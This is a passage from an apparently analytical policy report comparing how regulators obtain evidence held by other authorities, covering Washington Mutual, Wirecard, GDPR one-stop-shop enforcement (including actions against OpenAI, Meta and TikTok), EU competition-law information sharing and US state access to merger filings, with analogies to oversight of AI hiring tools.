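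The insurance fund lost nothing, because JPMorgan Chase bought the bank for $1.9 billion on the day it closed. The FDIC estimated that liquidating the bank would have cost the fund about $41 billion. A defender of the arrangement could fairly point out that the insurer's job was to protect the fund.

The fund avoided a loss because there was a buyer in the worst month of the financial crisis, so the outcome is weak evidence of good supervision. Shareholders did worse. Earlier in 2008, the bank's managers had turned down an offer from JPMorgan worth about $7 billion. Borrowers lost homes they had bought with loans they could not afford. IndyMac, another savings bank under the OTS, failed in July 2008 without such a buyer, and its failure used up 24% of the fund. The inspectors general found several of the same problems there, including an official rating of 2 until shortly before the bank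 failed.

### Wirecard's two tiers

Wirecard belonged to the DAX 30, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. It reported large revenues from partner firms that processed card payments on its behalf, and claimed to hold €1.9 billion of the proceeds in escrow accounts. On 22 June 2020 it announced that the money was missing.

Germany then divided the checking of listed companies' accounts between two bodies. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private body, examined accounts first. BaFin, the federal financial regulator, normally stepped in only after FREP had finished, but it could take over earlier if it had "substantial doubts" about how FREP was conducting the examination or about its result.

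The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national securities regulators, investigated how BaFin and FREP had handled the company between 2015 and 2020. Its reviewers already knew the outcome, and they wrote that they had tried to set this aside and had challenged each other about hindsight. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) concluded that BaFin could not properly assess whether it had substantial doubts, because it lacked precise information about what FREP was doing.

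BaFin's position resembled the FDIC's, but the FDIC asked repeatedly for information and met resistance, while BaFin seems to have been less persistent. ESMA attributed BaFin's lack of information both to what FREP supplied and to what BaFin asked for. But a regulator with no role in an ongoing examination may not know what to ask.

FREP examined Wirecard's 2014 accounts in 2015 and 2016, having chosen the company through its sampling and rotation method rather than on suspicion. During the examination, the press and whistleblowers made allegations about Wirecard. ESMA thought that FREP should have looked harder at these allegations and at items central to Wirecard's business, such as the money that customers owed the company. FREP found no error. In the following years, it didn't examine the accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017, and BaFin didn't ask it to.

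In early 2019 the press published serious allegations about the revenue from partner firms. BaFin asked FREP to examine the accounts for the first half of 2018 and set the questions. ESMA considered the initial questions appropriate, but neither BaFin nor FREP extended the examination to the partner business until October 2019, more than half a year after the press had raised the issue that later brought the company down.

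Secrecy rules made the division worse. ESMA found that they had sometimes prevented BaFin and FREP from exchanging information efficiently, a weakness it had already reported in 2017. The rules also applied to Germany's Audit Oversight Body, which supervises auditors. If it concluded that Wirecard's auditor had broken the audit rules, it couldn't tell BaFin or FREP, which most needed to know whether they could trust the audited accounts.

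Neither BaFin nor FREP believed it had the power to run a forensic investigation into fraud. The public prosecutor had that power, and both bodies had to notify the prosecutor if they suspected a crime. But they thought they had to meet another threshold first, because the law required strong grounds for a notification. ESMA doubted whether they had the powers to gather enough evidence from auditors and others to meet it, but did not check whether they had read the law correctly. BaFin notified the prosecutor on 18 June 2020, after Wirecard's auditor, EY, told it that confirmations of the €1.9 billion were false. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

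### Evidence that needed no gatekeeper

Newspapers had reported much of what the German authorities missed. FREP failed to pick up reports in the international press between 2016 and 2018. The BaFin team responsible for company accounts was unaware of some relevant articles, including ones that had made Wirecard's share price fall sharply. Other BaFin teams once received a complaint that should have raised suspicions about the accounting, but didn't pass it on because they thought it concerned only their own work.

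No law on access to evidence would have fixed these failures. The first step in the invented calculation for the equality body was that somebody becomes suspicious and makes a request, and much of the failure in Wirecard's case seems to have happened at that step. BaFin could not usefully check FREP's work if its accounting team didn't read the articles that its market-abuse team should also have been reading.

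A shortage of staff doesn't explain the failure to expose the fraud either. ESMA judged that both bodies had adequate resources and highly skilled people, and had assigned enough of them to Wirecard given their roles. This test is somewhat generous, since a body with a narrow role needs fewer people. But the finding still counts against the idea that better funding alone would have exposed the fraud.

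Other findings concern BaFin's independence. Members of its market-abuse team, which was supposed to supply intelligence about listed companies, had traded securities related to Wirecard. BaFin also reported to the finance ministry about the case often and in detail, sometimes before acting, though ESMA saw no concrete evidence that the ministry had influenced its decisions. ESMA's review focused on accounting, so it did not assess BaFin's two-month ban on short-selling Wirecard shares in early 2019, which stopped investors from opening new bets against the company. The ban suggests that BaFin was at least as worried about the company's critics as about its accounts, so it might have done little with better access to evidence.

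Direct access to Wirecard probably would not have been enough either. Its auditor, EY, could ask the company for any record, yet it approved the accounts for years before it discovered the false confirmations. Because the company was lying, its documents could not settle whether the money existed, and an investigator needed to ask the banks. An equality body that relies on a software firm's own technical file has a milder version of this problem.

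The private panel and the secrecy rules probably delayed BaFin in 2019, when it was already suspicious but still had to work through FREP. The evidence suggests that inattention was the bigger problem before then. The division of work may have encouraged it, since each body could assume that the other was watching. ESMA found that BaFin and FREP disagreed about what each was supposed to do when there were signs of fraud.

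### What replaced the two arrangements

The inspectors general recommended in April 2010 that the FDIC renegotiate the 2002 agreement, and the FDIC's board approved a new one in July. Thompson, Murton and Glassman (2010), in *Approval of the Interagency Memorandum of Understanding on Special Examinations*, the staff memo that put it to the board, set out four groups of banks that the FDIC could examine:

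- banks with an official rating of 3, 4 or 5, or too little capital, as before;
- banks with a better official rating whose risk was high by the FDIC's own measures, such as the price it charged them for insurance;
- large, complex banks, whatever their rating;
- banks whose corporate group had borrowed more than $5 billion under the FDIC's crisis guarantee programme.

The second and third groups removed most of the circularity, because the FDIC could now meet the threshold with its own figures, or without showing any risk if the bank was big enough. Washington Mutual would almost certainly have been in the third group because of its size, and the FDIC could have kept up to three full-time staff there. The limit was five for banking groups with at least $750 billion in assets.

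Under the new agreement, if the primary regulator refused to let the FDIC join its examination, the FDIC now had only to give notice before doing the work separately. It still had to use the other regulator's reports as far as possible, and to explain why they were not enough before asking a bank for information directly. But all four agencies acknowledged in writing that the FDIC's board could order an examination of any bank, inside or outside the agreement. The board delegated that decision to the FDIC's chairman, so staff no longer had to persuade a board on which the other regulators sat.

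Congress abolished the OTS in the same month through the Dodd-Frank Act. Other bank regulators took over the OTS's work in July 2011, with the agency that already supervised national banks becoming the supervisor of most federal savings banks.

This makes it hard to tell whether the agreement caused any later improvement. Cooperation could have improved because the rules were better, because the most resistant gatekeeper had disappeared, or because every regulator had just been through a crisis and wanted a second opinion. Failures also became much rarer as the economy recovered, and would have done so under almost any rules about who could read loan files.

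Germany went further in 2021, passing a law that ended FREP's first-tier role and made BaFin solely responsible for checking listed companies' accounts from the start of 2022. BaFin no longer has to form doubts about another body's examination before starting its own.

ESMA published its *Follow-up Report to the fast-track peer review* in July 2024. According to the press release reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024), ESMA found that Germany had substantially strengthened its system. BaFin had wider investigative powers, could exchange information more freely, and had improved how it selected and examined companies. It had also adopted conflict-of-interest rules for all its staff. Börsen-Zeitung's *ESMA assesses BaFin reform* reported that ESMA still wanted BaFin's independence from the government to be clearer and the disclosure rules for its employees' share dealing to be stricter.

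This result is more favourable and better documented than any of the American results, but it covers only powers and procedures. ESMA could confirm that BaFin may now demand evidence it could not demand before, but not whether BaFin catches false accounts sooner, because nobody knows how many remain undiscovered. Germany also changed several things at once, so even if detection clearly improved, it would be impossible to tell how much was due to officials starting to read the foreign press and how much to ending the two-tier system.

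### The banks that did not fail

Investigators opened the files on Washington Mutual and Wirecard because both had collapsed, so the two cases are poor evidence of how often a gatekeeper causes harm. Suppose regulators quarrel over access at 500 of 1,000 banks, and 1% of banks fail whether or not there is a quarrel. Investigators would then find angry emails in the files of five of the ten failed banks, even though the quarrels made no difference. The equally angry emails about the 495 banks that survived would go unpublished.

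The FDIC Office of Inspector General's audit is useful because it counted requests at both failed banks and banks that had not failed. In the three and a half years to March 1999, FDIC staff joined 90 examinations by other regulators, and the auditors learned of three initial refusals. Between October 1999 and February 2001, staff joined another 89, with no refusals. Over the two periods, the other regulators agreed at once about 98% of the time.

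Other regulators granted nearly all of the FDIC's requests to join examinations, but two of the three banks involved in the refusals later failed, at an estimated cost of $1.13 billion to the insurance funds. An average grant rate can hide refusals in the cases that matter most. These failures don't show that the refusals made things worse, however, because the FDIC asked to join examinations when it was already worried about a bank. The banks it asked about were therefore more likely than most to fail, whether or not the request was granted. Measuring the effect of the refusals would require comparing these three banks with equally worrying ones where the FDIC was allowed to join.

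The details of one refusal also weaken the case. In February 1998 the regulator of national banks refused to let the FDIC join an examination of the First National Bank of Keystone, in West Virginia, planned for August. It reversed that decision in June but limited the number of FDIC examiners. The FDIC therefore lost no examination time because of the refusal itself. The regulator closed the bank in September 1999, after finding evidence of apparent fraud that had used up the bank's capital. The limit on examiners may have mattered, but the bank stayed open for more than a year after the FDIC gained access.

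At Superior Bank, in Illinois, the refusal lasted longer. In January 1999 the OTS turned down the FDIC's request to join that month's examination and instead offered a meeting away from the bank, about a week before the examination ended. The FDIC found the meeting of limited use. The bank failed in July 2001. Earlier access seems more likely to have helped in this case, because the FDIC had already identified the risky assets it wanted to inspect.

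The auditors interviewed nobody at the other regulators, so they heard only one side of each dispute. The 98% figure also leaves out requests that FDIC staff never made because they expected a refusal or didn't want to take a case to the board. Even when the other regulators agreed to a request, the auditors found delays and restrictions in several examinations from 2000 and 2001. In one, the primary regulator knew of alleged fraud at a bank and did not tell the FDIC, which learned of it after an outsider inquired. None of these banks had cost the insurance fund anything by the time of the audit.

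The two big failures leave little doubt about two narrower points. First, a gatekeeper can use its own favourable assessment of a firm as grounds for keeping a second authority out, and OTS officials did so in writing. Second, a threshold based on doubts about another body's work can be unusable when the second authority can't see that work. An AI law would have the same defect, even if every official behaved well, if an equality body had to show that a hiring system was risky according to the market surveillance authority's own assessment before it could see the records.

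Estimating how much such rules reduce detection requires records of more routine cases. The 2010 agreement came with a reporting requirement that could provide useful ones. The FDIC's staff must report to its board every quarter on special examinations, including their preliminary findings and any concerns that the primary regulator raised. Those reports cover banks that recover as well as banks that fail, so a researcher with access to them could compare the FDIC's findings with what the primary regulator had already concluded about the same bank.

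## Does a lead data protection authority delay the discovery of harm?

The FDIC had to negotiate for access to Washington Mutual, whereas the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives an authority that needs evidence from another country's authority the right to an answer within a month. But the GDPR puts one authority in charge of most cases against a company that operates across borders, an arrangement called the one-stop-shop. Critics blame it for weak enforcement against big technology companies, many of which have their EU head office in Ireland. The Irish authority's cross-border cases are slow, but so are its purely domestic ones. There is less evidence that the arrangement delays the discovery of harm, and that evidence is more about questions the lead authority left out than about cases it took too long to finish.

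### How the one-stop-shop works

*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, is normally enforced by each national authority in its own country. It makes an exception for cross-border processing, in which a company uses personal data through offices in several EU countries, or in a way that substantially affects people in several. The authority in the country of the company's main establishment, usually its EU head office, then takes the lead. If the company has no office in the EU, there is no lead authority and every national authority can act on its own.

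The arrangement doesn't cover public bodies, so a country's own authority oversees its welfare agency's algorithm. An authority can also handle a complaint that affects people only in its own country, but it must tell the lead authority, which has three weeks to decide whether to take the case.

Article 58 gives all the authorities the same investigative powers, including the power to order a company to provide information or open its premises. But Article 56 makes the lead authority the company's "sole interlocutor" for cross-border processing. Suppose the hiring software firm has its head office in Dublin and trains its models on applicants from ten countries. The Portuguese authority could still ask a Portuguese retail chain how it screens its own applicants, but it would normally have to ask the Irish authority about the training.

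A data protection authority other than the lead would have stronger rights than Article 77 of the AI Act gives rights authorities, a group that includes data protection authorities. Under Articles 60 to 62 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the lead authority must share all relevant information without delay. Another authority can request particular records, or ask the lead to carry out an inspection, if it explains why. The lead can refuse only if it isn't competent or if complying would break the law. If it doesn't respond within a month, the other authority can take temporary measures in its own country without proving urgency.

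The lead authority can meet the deadline merely by reporting on its progress. The right to take part in joint investigations may be stronger. An authority has this right if the processing is likely to affect a significant number of people in its country. Its staff can also use investigative powers abroad if the host country's law allows it, but only with the host authority's staff present.

When the lead authority finishes investigating, it sends the others a draft decision. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection", and if none does, the draft binds them all. If the lead rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute under Article 65. The Board has a month to reach a two-thirds majority, or two months in a complex case. After that, a simple majority is enough. The lead must then base its final decision on the Board's.

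In exceptional circumstances, Article 66 allows an authority that sees an urgent need to protect people to act immediately in its own country, for up to three months, without waiting for the lead authority. It can also ask the Board to step in where the lead authority has failed to act, and the European Union's text requires the Board to answer within two weeks. These powers are useful against a harm that an authority already knows about, but an authority with only a suspicion would struggle to show urgency.

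### The Irish caseload

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had its busiest year in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It received 16,160 new cases, 45% more than in 2024, and 3,385 of them entered its complaint-handling process. It concluded 2,569 complaints, about two-thirds of them from earlier years, so the number of open complaints grew by roughly 800. The DPC attributes some of the extra work to people using AI tools to write their complaints, which often include more documents and sometimes invalid requests.

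Most of these complaints were domestic. The DPC concluded 208 cross-border complaints, up from 145 the year before. It also received 1,015 requests for assistance from other European authorities, about four every working day, while its staff of 295 had many Irish cases to handle. The count doesn't show how many requests got a useful answer.

The DPC can defend its record by citing €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018, far more than most authorities have issued. The privacy campaign group noyb criticised that record in 2025, when Niamh Sweeney, a former Meta public policy executive, became one of Ireland's three data protection commissioners. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) quotes noyb's view that the DPC has "de facto not enforced the GDPR against US Big Tech" and that only 0.6% of the fines had been collected.

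The DPC's own figures support noyb's point that it collects little of what it fines. It imposed more than €530 million in fines in 2025 and collected €125,000, all of it from a Dublin education board. But an Irish court must confirm a fine before the DPC can collect it, and companies appeal the large ones. An unpaid fine fails as a remedy, but the DPC had to find a breach to impose it, so the low collection rate is poor evidence that the DPC overlooks breaches.

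How long inquiries take is more relevant, and the domestic cases are a useful comparison. The DPC opened its inquiry into TikTok's transfers of European users' data to China in September 2021 and fined the company €530 million in April 2025, with the agreement of the other authorities. That was slow, but the DPC's inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore has taken longer. It began in October 2019, and the DPC completed its inquiry reports in March 2021 and issued a draft decision in December 2025. No foreign authority had a say in that case, so consultation across borders can't explain the wait.

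The University of Limerick reported a dozen data breaches between 2018 and 2020 and got its decision in December 2025. In Portugal, the authority opened 3,201 proceedings in 2025 and issued two fines totalling €47,000, which it blames partly on a paper-based procedure. Much of the delay in big cross-border cases probably comes from the same ordinary administrative slowness. But a slow procedure in Tullamore affects patients in the Irish Midlands, while under the one-stop-shop a slow inquiry into a social network affects users in every EU country, and the other authorities usually have to wait for it.

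### Slow cases and unasked questions

In Tullamore and Limerick, the authority already knew about the problem, so the long wait delayed proof and remedy rather than detection. Such a delay can still do a lot of damage, particularly if the harm continues in the meantime.

Settlements are more worrying. The DPC notified other authorities of 163 amicable resolutions in 2025, so most cross-border complaints probably end this way. A rejected job applicant might complain that the software firm ignored her request for her data, then be satisfied when she receives her file, without anyone having compared her score with other applicants' scores. The authority could still investigate the wider practice, but it would have one less reason to.

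The clearest example of a question left unexamined began in 2018, when people in Belgium, Germany and Austria complained about how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used their data for behavioural advertising (McCann FitzGerald, *General Court Upholds Broader Role for EDPB in OSS System*). Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) investigated, but other authorities objected that it had not examined whether the services used especially sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions. The European Data Protection Board agreed and instructed the DPC to carry out new investigations.

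The DPC went to court instead. It had argued that the Board "does not have a general supervision role akin to national courts", according to IAPP's *Court upholds EDPB's authority after challenge from Ireland's DPC*. The argument has some merit, because the Board doesn't pay for the investigations it orders, and an authority with a growing backlog has to choose what not to investigate.

In January 2025, the General Court of the European Union ruled against the DPC in all three of its cases, *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board*. The court held that the Board can issue binding instructions to a lead authority to widen its investigation, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. The ruling came more than six years after the complaints, and the authorities had spent the last two of those years disputing whether anyone had to investigate. It was open to appeal on points of law,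 so it may not be final.

The Board's power is valuable because it lets other authorities correct a lead authority that has asked too little. But that power depends on an objection to a draft decision, and there is no draft if the lead authority never opens a case. Companies can also now contest the Board's decisions in court. In February 2026 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned an order that had ruled WhatsApp's challenge to one of these decisions inadmissible, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice upholds WhatsApp's appeal*.

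An earlier ruling dealt with whether other authorities can act without the lead. In 2015 Belgium's authority sued Facebook for tracking people across the web, including people without accounts, through cookies and the buttons that other websites embed. Facebook argued that once the GDPR applied, only the Irish authority could pursue it. In *Facebook Belgium* (case C-645/19), the Court of Justice decided in June 2021 that a non-lead authority can still sue in its own courts, but only if the GDPR gives it competence to act and it first follows the cooperation procedures. Local and urgent cases qualify, and a case where the lead has failed to answer a request for assistance may also qualify if the Board then supports further action.

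An authority therefore can't sue just because it would have investigated differently. The ruling also helps an authority most when it already has its evidence. Belgium's authority had its evidence, since a researcher can use an ordinary web browser to see which cookies a page sets. Outsiders can't see what data a company used to train a model.

### OpenAI before and after its Irish office

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with no office in the EU, so around thirty national authorities could act against it independently. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's authority, the Garante, responded to press reports by temporarily banning ChatGPT from processing the data of people in Italy. Within weeks OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's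 *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

The Garante kept investigating and opened formal proceedings in January 2024. Three weeks later the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment, which made the DPC the lead authority. The Garante sent the DPC the file on violations it considered ongoing but kept the ones it considered finished. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for the finished violations, including failing to report the data breach and training its models without first identifying a legal basis.

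On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante was no longer competent to make it. The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company acquires an EU establishment before the final decision. It rejected the Garante's distinction between finished and ongoing violations, partly because a court would have to examine the merits to determine who was competent to judge them. It found that none of the exceptions applied, including the one in *Facebook Belgium*. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. The next day, the Garante was still waiting for the court's reasoning and had not decided whether to appeal.

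Christakis and Monga (2026) argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the Rome court's ruling may leave some conduct beyond the reach of any authority. A lead authority has competence because the company is established in its country. If the conduct ended before the company was established there, they doubt that Ireland can punish it, and the court has stopped Italy from doing so. They give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment that a dozen European authorities are investigating. If DeepSeek opened an EU office a month before one of them issued a fine, the fine would be invalid under the court's reasoning.

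The 2019 opinion suggests the opposite, since transferring a case to an authority that can't decide it would make little sense. But the opinion is guidance, not legislation, and the Rome court never explained how Ireland would acquire competence over the earlier period. Only the Court of Justice can settle this for the whole EU.

Several other authorities had already handed their OpenAI files to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). A Cross-Border Data Forum article noted that by March 2026 no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period. Its author recalled an official at one authority saying, shortly after the Italian fine, that a decision on OpenAI was ready and would appear soon. That decision was never published. In 2025 the DPC announced three new inquiries, into a children's hospital service, TikTok and X. None concerned OpenAI, though the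 DPC may be working through the OpenAI files without having announced it.

An authority acting alone banned ChatGPT in ten days, while two years under a lead authority produced no public decision. This is only weak evidence against the one-stop-shop, because it comes from one company. In 2023 every authority had the power that Italy's Garante used, but only the Garante used it to ban ChatGPT, so the difference may be due more to its boldness than to who was in charge. OpenAI had also changed by 2024, partly because of the ban, so there may have been less need for urgent action.

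Ireland has also moved quickly as lead authority. In June 2024 it got Meta to pause plans to train AI models on Europeans' public posts, and the pause lasted almost a year. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using public posts to train its Grok chatbot, and X agreed within weeks to stop that processing permanently. Italy learned of the ChatGPT fault from the news rather than an inspection, much as Ireland's Data Protection Commission first contacted X about sexualised Grok images after media reports.

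Direct access to a company does not guarantee that a lead authority gets good evidence. Throughout the first TikTok inquiry, the company maintained that it did not store European users' data on servers in China. In April 2025 it told the DPC that it had discovered in February that some data had been stored there. The DPC opened a second inquiry in July and inspected TikTok's offices in November. Portuguese or Italian officials with the same documents would presumably have read the same false statement. We cannot know whether they would have asked for an inspection sooner.

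### New deadlines from April 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) adds detailed procedures for cross-border GDPR cases. Its cooperation rules apply only to complaints lodged and own-initiative investigations opened after 2 April 2027, so they will not speed up any current case.

| Step | GDPR alone | With the new regulation |
|---|---|---|
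| Local authority forwards a complaint | No fixed limit | 6 weeks |
| Lead confirms that it is competent | No fixed limit | 6 weeks |
| Lead sends others a summary of the key issues | Not required | 3 months after confirming |
| Lead shares relevant information | "Without delay" | Within a week of its becoming available |
| Lead submits a draft decision | "Without delay" | 15 months after confirming, plus up to 12 in exceptional cases |
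| Dispute over what a complaint case should cover | Objection to the draft decision | Board decides before the draft |

The one-week rule may matter more for detection than the longer deadlines. It covers the lead authority's requests to a company and the documents it gets back, which the lead must put in an electronic file that the other authorities can open remotely. A specialist in Lisbon could then notice a missing column in a log without knowing in advance which log to request. Once an investigation exists, this comes close to direct access. The lead can skip the summary of key issues in cases it considers straightforward, unless any other authority concerned objects within two weeks.

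The early summary should also prevent a repeat of the fight over sensitive data. If the authorities can't agree on the scope of an investigation into a complaint, the lead must ask the Board for an urgent decision. In exchange, an authority that doesn't comment on the scope at the start can normally challenge it later only if the lead fails to investigate the agreed scope or if new facts reveal a significant risk. The authorities will therefore have to spot a missing question within four to six weeks, when they know least about the case. The duty to go to the Board covers only complaints, so a lead authority keeps more control over what to look for when it investigates on its own initiative.

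The time limits are long enough that a complaint could take about two and a half years to reach a draft decision without anyone missing a deadline, even if the Board never had to rule on its scope. A company that kept its logs for only the AI Act's six-month minimum could have deleted them long before then, unless the lead authority had asked for them early. Under the regulation, a step taken late is still valid. A complainant can cite the missed deadline in court. An authority that has warned of a need to protect people can take temporary measures of its own, but only after the lead authority has extended the time limit and missed it again.

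None of these deadlines helps with a harm that nobody has reported. The 15-month period starts when the lead authority accepts competence over a complaint, and it isn't clear when it starts in an own-initiative case. It doesn't start at all if neither a complainant nor the lead authority suspects anything.

The regulation should at least produce better figures. The Board will have to publish the average duration of concluded cases every year, though this leaves out open ones. It must also publish how many investigations authorities have requested from one another. If it broke that number down by country and added how many requests led to an investigation, it would have the first systematic count of suspicions that a lead authority did not pursue.

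## How do competition agencies get evidence that another agency holds?

Under EU competition law, if companies fix prices in Portugal and Spain, either country's competition authority, both authorities, or the European Commission can investigate, and each has its own powers to demand evidence. The law has no equivalent of the lead data protection authority. These agencies mostly need one another's help to get evidence they can't reach themselves, such as files held in offices in another country. American state attorneys general have had a harder time, because federal agencies hold the best evidence about planned mergers and the law forbids those agencies to share it.

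### Sharing inside the European network

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) sets the rules for Europe. Under Article 11, a national authority that investigates a cartel or an abuse of market power under EU law must inform the Commission in writing before, or without delay after, its first formal investigative step. At least 30 days before ordering a company to stop, it must send the Commission a summary of the case and its planned decision. The Commission must send national authorities copies of its most important documents, and others on request if they need them to assess the case.

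The first notice can also go to other national authorities, which may help them a little in discovering possible violations, but only after one authority has already become suspicious. For example, if the Portuguese authority reports that it is about to search a cement maker, its Spanish counterpart may start to wonder about cement prices in Spain.

Article 12 lets the authorities exchange any evidence, including confidential material, and use it in their own cases. National authorities don't have to share evidence with each other, so the Portuguese authority could decline to send its file. The recipient can use the material as evidence only on the subject for which the sender collected it, and only to enforce EU competition law, or national competition law applied to the same case with the same result. Individuals get extra protection, so a country that imprisons price-fixers can't jail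 a manager on evidence from a country that penalises only companies.

These limits apply to using material "in evidence" and don't settle whether an authority may use it as a lead. The Court of Justice considered an older version of the rules in 1992, in a case about Spanish banks (C-67/91). It held that national authorities could not use the Commission's information as proof in national cases. But they did not have to suffer "acute amnesia", and could take the information into account when deciding whether to open a national case. They would then have to collect the evidence again. The reasoning probably still holds, since Article 28 of the current regulation restricts use in a similar way.

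Under such a rule, an equality body could learn from another agency's file that a retail chain interviews few older applicants, and then order the chain to produce the records, if it had the power. In practice, the equality body would never see the file, because Article 28 also forbids competition officials to disclose professional secrets outside the exchanges the regulation permits.

Under Article 22, the Portuguese authority may search a Lisbon office on behalf of the Spanish one, using its own powers under Portuguese law. If the Commission asks for a search, the national authority must carry it out. These searches mostly help to build a case, because the authority that asks has to know which company to search and what for.

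The Commission can use the regulation's strongest tool for discovery without relying on another agency. Under Article 17, it can investigate a whole sector when rigid prices, trade patterns or other circumstances suggest that competition may be restricted. It can then demand information from companies it has no particular reason to suspect.

### Why a confession gets extra protection

Cartels are secret, and many cases begin when one member confesses. Competition authorities encourage this through leniency programmes, in which the first company to report a cartel can escape a fine. But one authority's promise does not bind the others, so if it shares the confession, another authority could still fine the company.

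Suppose a company belongs to a cartel in four countries and would face a €10 million fine in each. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the authorities will discover the whole cartel, so silence costs it €8 million on average. If it confesses in one country and that authority passes the confession to the other three, it escapes one fine and pays €30 million. Confessing would look cheaper than silence only if the company thought the chance of discovery was above 75%.

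The European network therefore has two special rules for cases that began with a leniency application. Other authorities may not use the Article 11 notice as grounds for opening their own investigations. And an authority normally needs the applicant's consent before passing on what the applicant supplied. Consent is not needed if the company has also applied to the receiving authority for leniency over the same cartel, or if the receiving authority promises in writing not to use the material, or anything it gathers afterwards, to punish the applicant.

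Because of the ban on opening investigations, the Spanish authority might read about a cartel that operates in Spain and be unable to act on the notice. It could still act on a tip from somewhere else, which is why a cautious company applies to several authorities at once. The network accepts this drawback because without the confession there might have been no notice.

The written promise is more interesting for other fields, because it protects the company that disclosed the evidence while letting the second authority use that evidence against the rest of the cartel. The idea transfers only partly to AI. A biased hiring tool usually has one provider, so a promise not to punish the provider might leave only the employers who used the tool to be held responsible for the harm. The AI Act also already requires providers to report serious incidents. But a reporting duty doesn't cover results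 from tests that were never run, and a software firm that expects every test result to end up in a discrimination case has a reason not to test for age bias at all.

### Merger filings that states could not see

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a merger above a certain size to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, supply information and wait, usually for 30 days, before completing the deal. Before the Act, the two agencies often learned about a merger too late, and knew too little about it, to stop it before the companies combined their operations. State attorneys general can also sue to block mergers under federal law, but the Act did not give them the filings. Section 7A(h) bars anyone from making the filings "public", with exceptions for Congress and for disclosures relevant to administrative or judicial proceedings.

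For some years it was unclear whether a state attorney general who promised secrecy counted as part of the public. The FTC's general counsels had sometimes given states access, and two of its commissioners said this had been routine since at least 1979. The Justice Department always refused. In early 1984 Connecticut, Minnesota, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island asked the FTC for material on Texaco's $10.1 billion purchase of Getty Oil, and Texas asked for material on the merger of Chevron and Gulf. The commissioners voted three to two that they had no authority to share it. The states sued, and two federal appeals courts ruled against them.

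In *Mattox v. Federal Trade Commission* (1985), the Fifth Circuit gave weight to how the two federal agencies read the Act. The court also suggested why Congress might have wanted secrecy. Companies might file less promptly and completely if more officials could read their filings, and sharing might "balkanize" the review of mergers that affected the whole economy. The court pointed out that Texas wanted the papers for a possible challenge to a merger that the FTC had already tentatively approved.

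The Second Circuit reached the same result in *Lieberman v. Federal Trade Commission* (1985) without deferring to the agencies. The judges reasoned that Congress would not have needed an exception for itself if "public" meant only people outside government. They also doubted that Congress wanted "the staffs of fifty state attorneys general sitting as oversight committees" over federal decisions.

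Both rulings are defensible readings of the statute but weaker arguments about good oversight. A state that reviews a merger the FTC has approved provides a second opinion, and when American banks lost one of their two sets of examiners, the ratings they received became more lenient. The worry about incomplete filings has some force, but less than it has for leniency programs, because the law requires merging companies to file but doesn't require anyone to confess to a cartel.

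The Second Circuit also noted that winning might not have helped the states much. Even if the court had found that the FTC was free to share, the FTC could still have refused, and several courts had held that they couldn't review such a refusal. California's Office of Emergency Services has the same freedom over AI incident reports.

The two oil mergers were public knowledge, but the states needed the filings to work out whether the merged companies would charge more for petrol in Hartford or Houston. Secrecy therefore made it harder to detect the mergers' likely effect on prices. The problem is worse when companies have not announced a deal, because a state doesn't know there is anything to ask for.

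### Waivers

Merging companies can waive confidentiality so that agencies can share their evidence. Under a programme that began in 1992, the FTC gave participating states certain information and a limited analysis if the companies agreed. The states had to certify once that they would keep the material confidential. The FTC's *Protocol for Coordination in Merger Investigations* describes a broader arrangement, in which the companies agree to give the states everything they have given the federal agencies and send a letter waiving confidentiality.

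A company may agree to a waiver because the state can often subpoena the same documents anyway, and one coordinated review is likely to be cheaper and quicker than two. A company has little reason to offer its file to an attorney general who hasn't asked, so waivers help states build cases they are already interested in but rarely help them find new ones. Waivers also leave the company under investigation in control of access, just as AI developers choose whether to let Britain's AI Security Institute test their models.

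### Making companies send a copy

In 2024 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, drafted one that requires a company to send its state attorney general the same form it files with the federal agencies. The federal secrecy rule restricts what those agencies may disclose, but it doesn't stop a state from getting the form from the company. The model law covers a company that has its principal place of business in the state, or annual net sales there of at least 20% of the federal filing threshold. That 20% came to $26.78 million in 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *State Pre-Merger Notification Legislation Tracker* (2026).

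| State | Status | Main differences from the model law |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | In force since 27 July 2025 | Also covers health care providers doing business in the state |
| Colorado | In force since 6 August 2025 | None of substance |
| California | Signed 10 February 2026, in force from 1 January 2027 | Copy due within one business day of the federal filing |
| Indiana | Passed the Senate in January 2026, then went to a House committee | Three days to correct a missed filing before enforcement |

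In April 2026, Barnes & Thornburg's *The Golden State Goes HSR* still counted three states with such laws. A Utah bill had passed one chamber in 2025, and legislators had introduced others in West Virginia, Hawaii and the District of Columbia. According to Mondaq's *State-by-State Pre-Merger Notifications Expand*, New York's Senate passed a bill with a similar filing requirement in June 2025, but the bill also needed approval from the Assembly and the governor.

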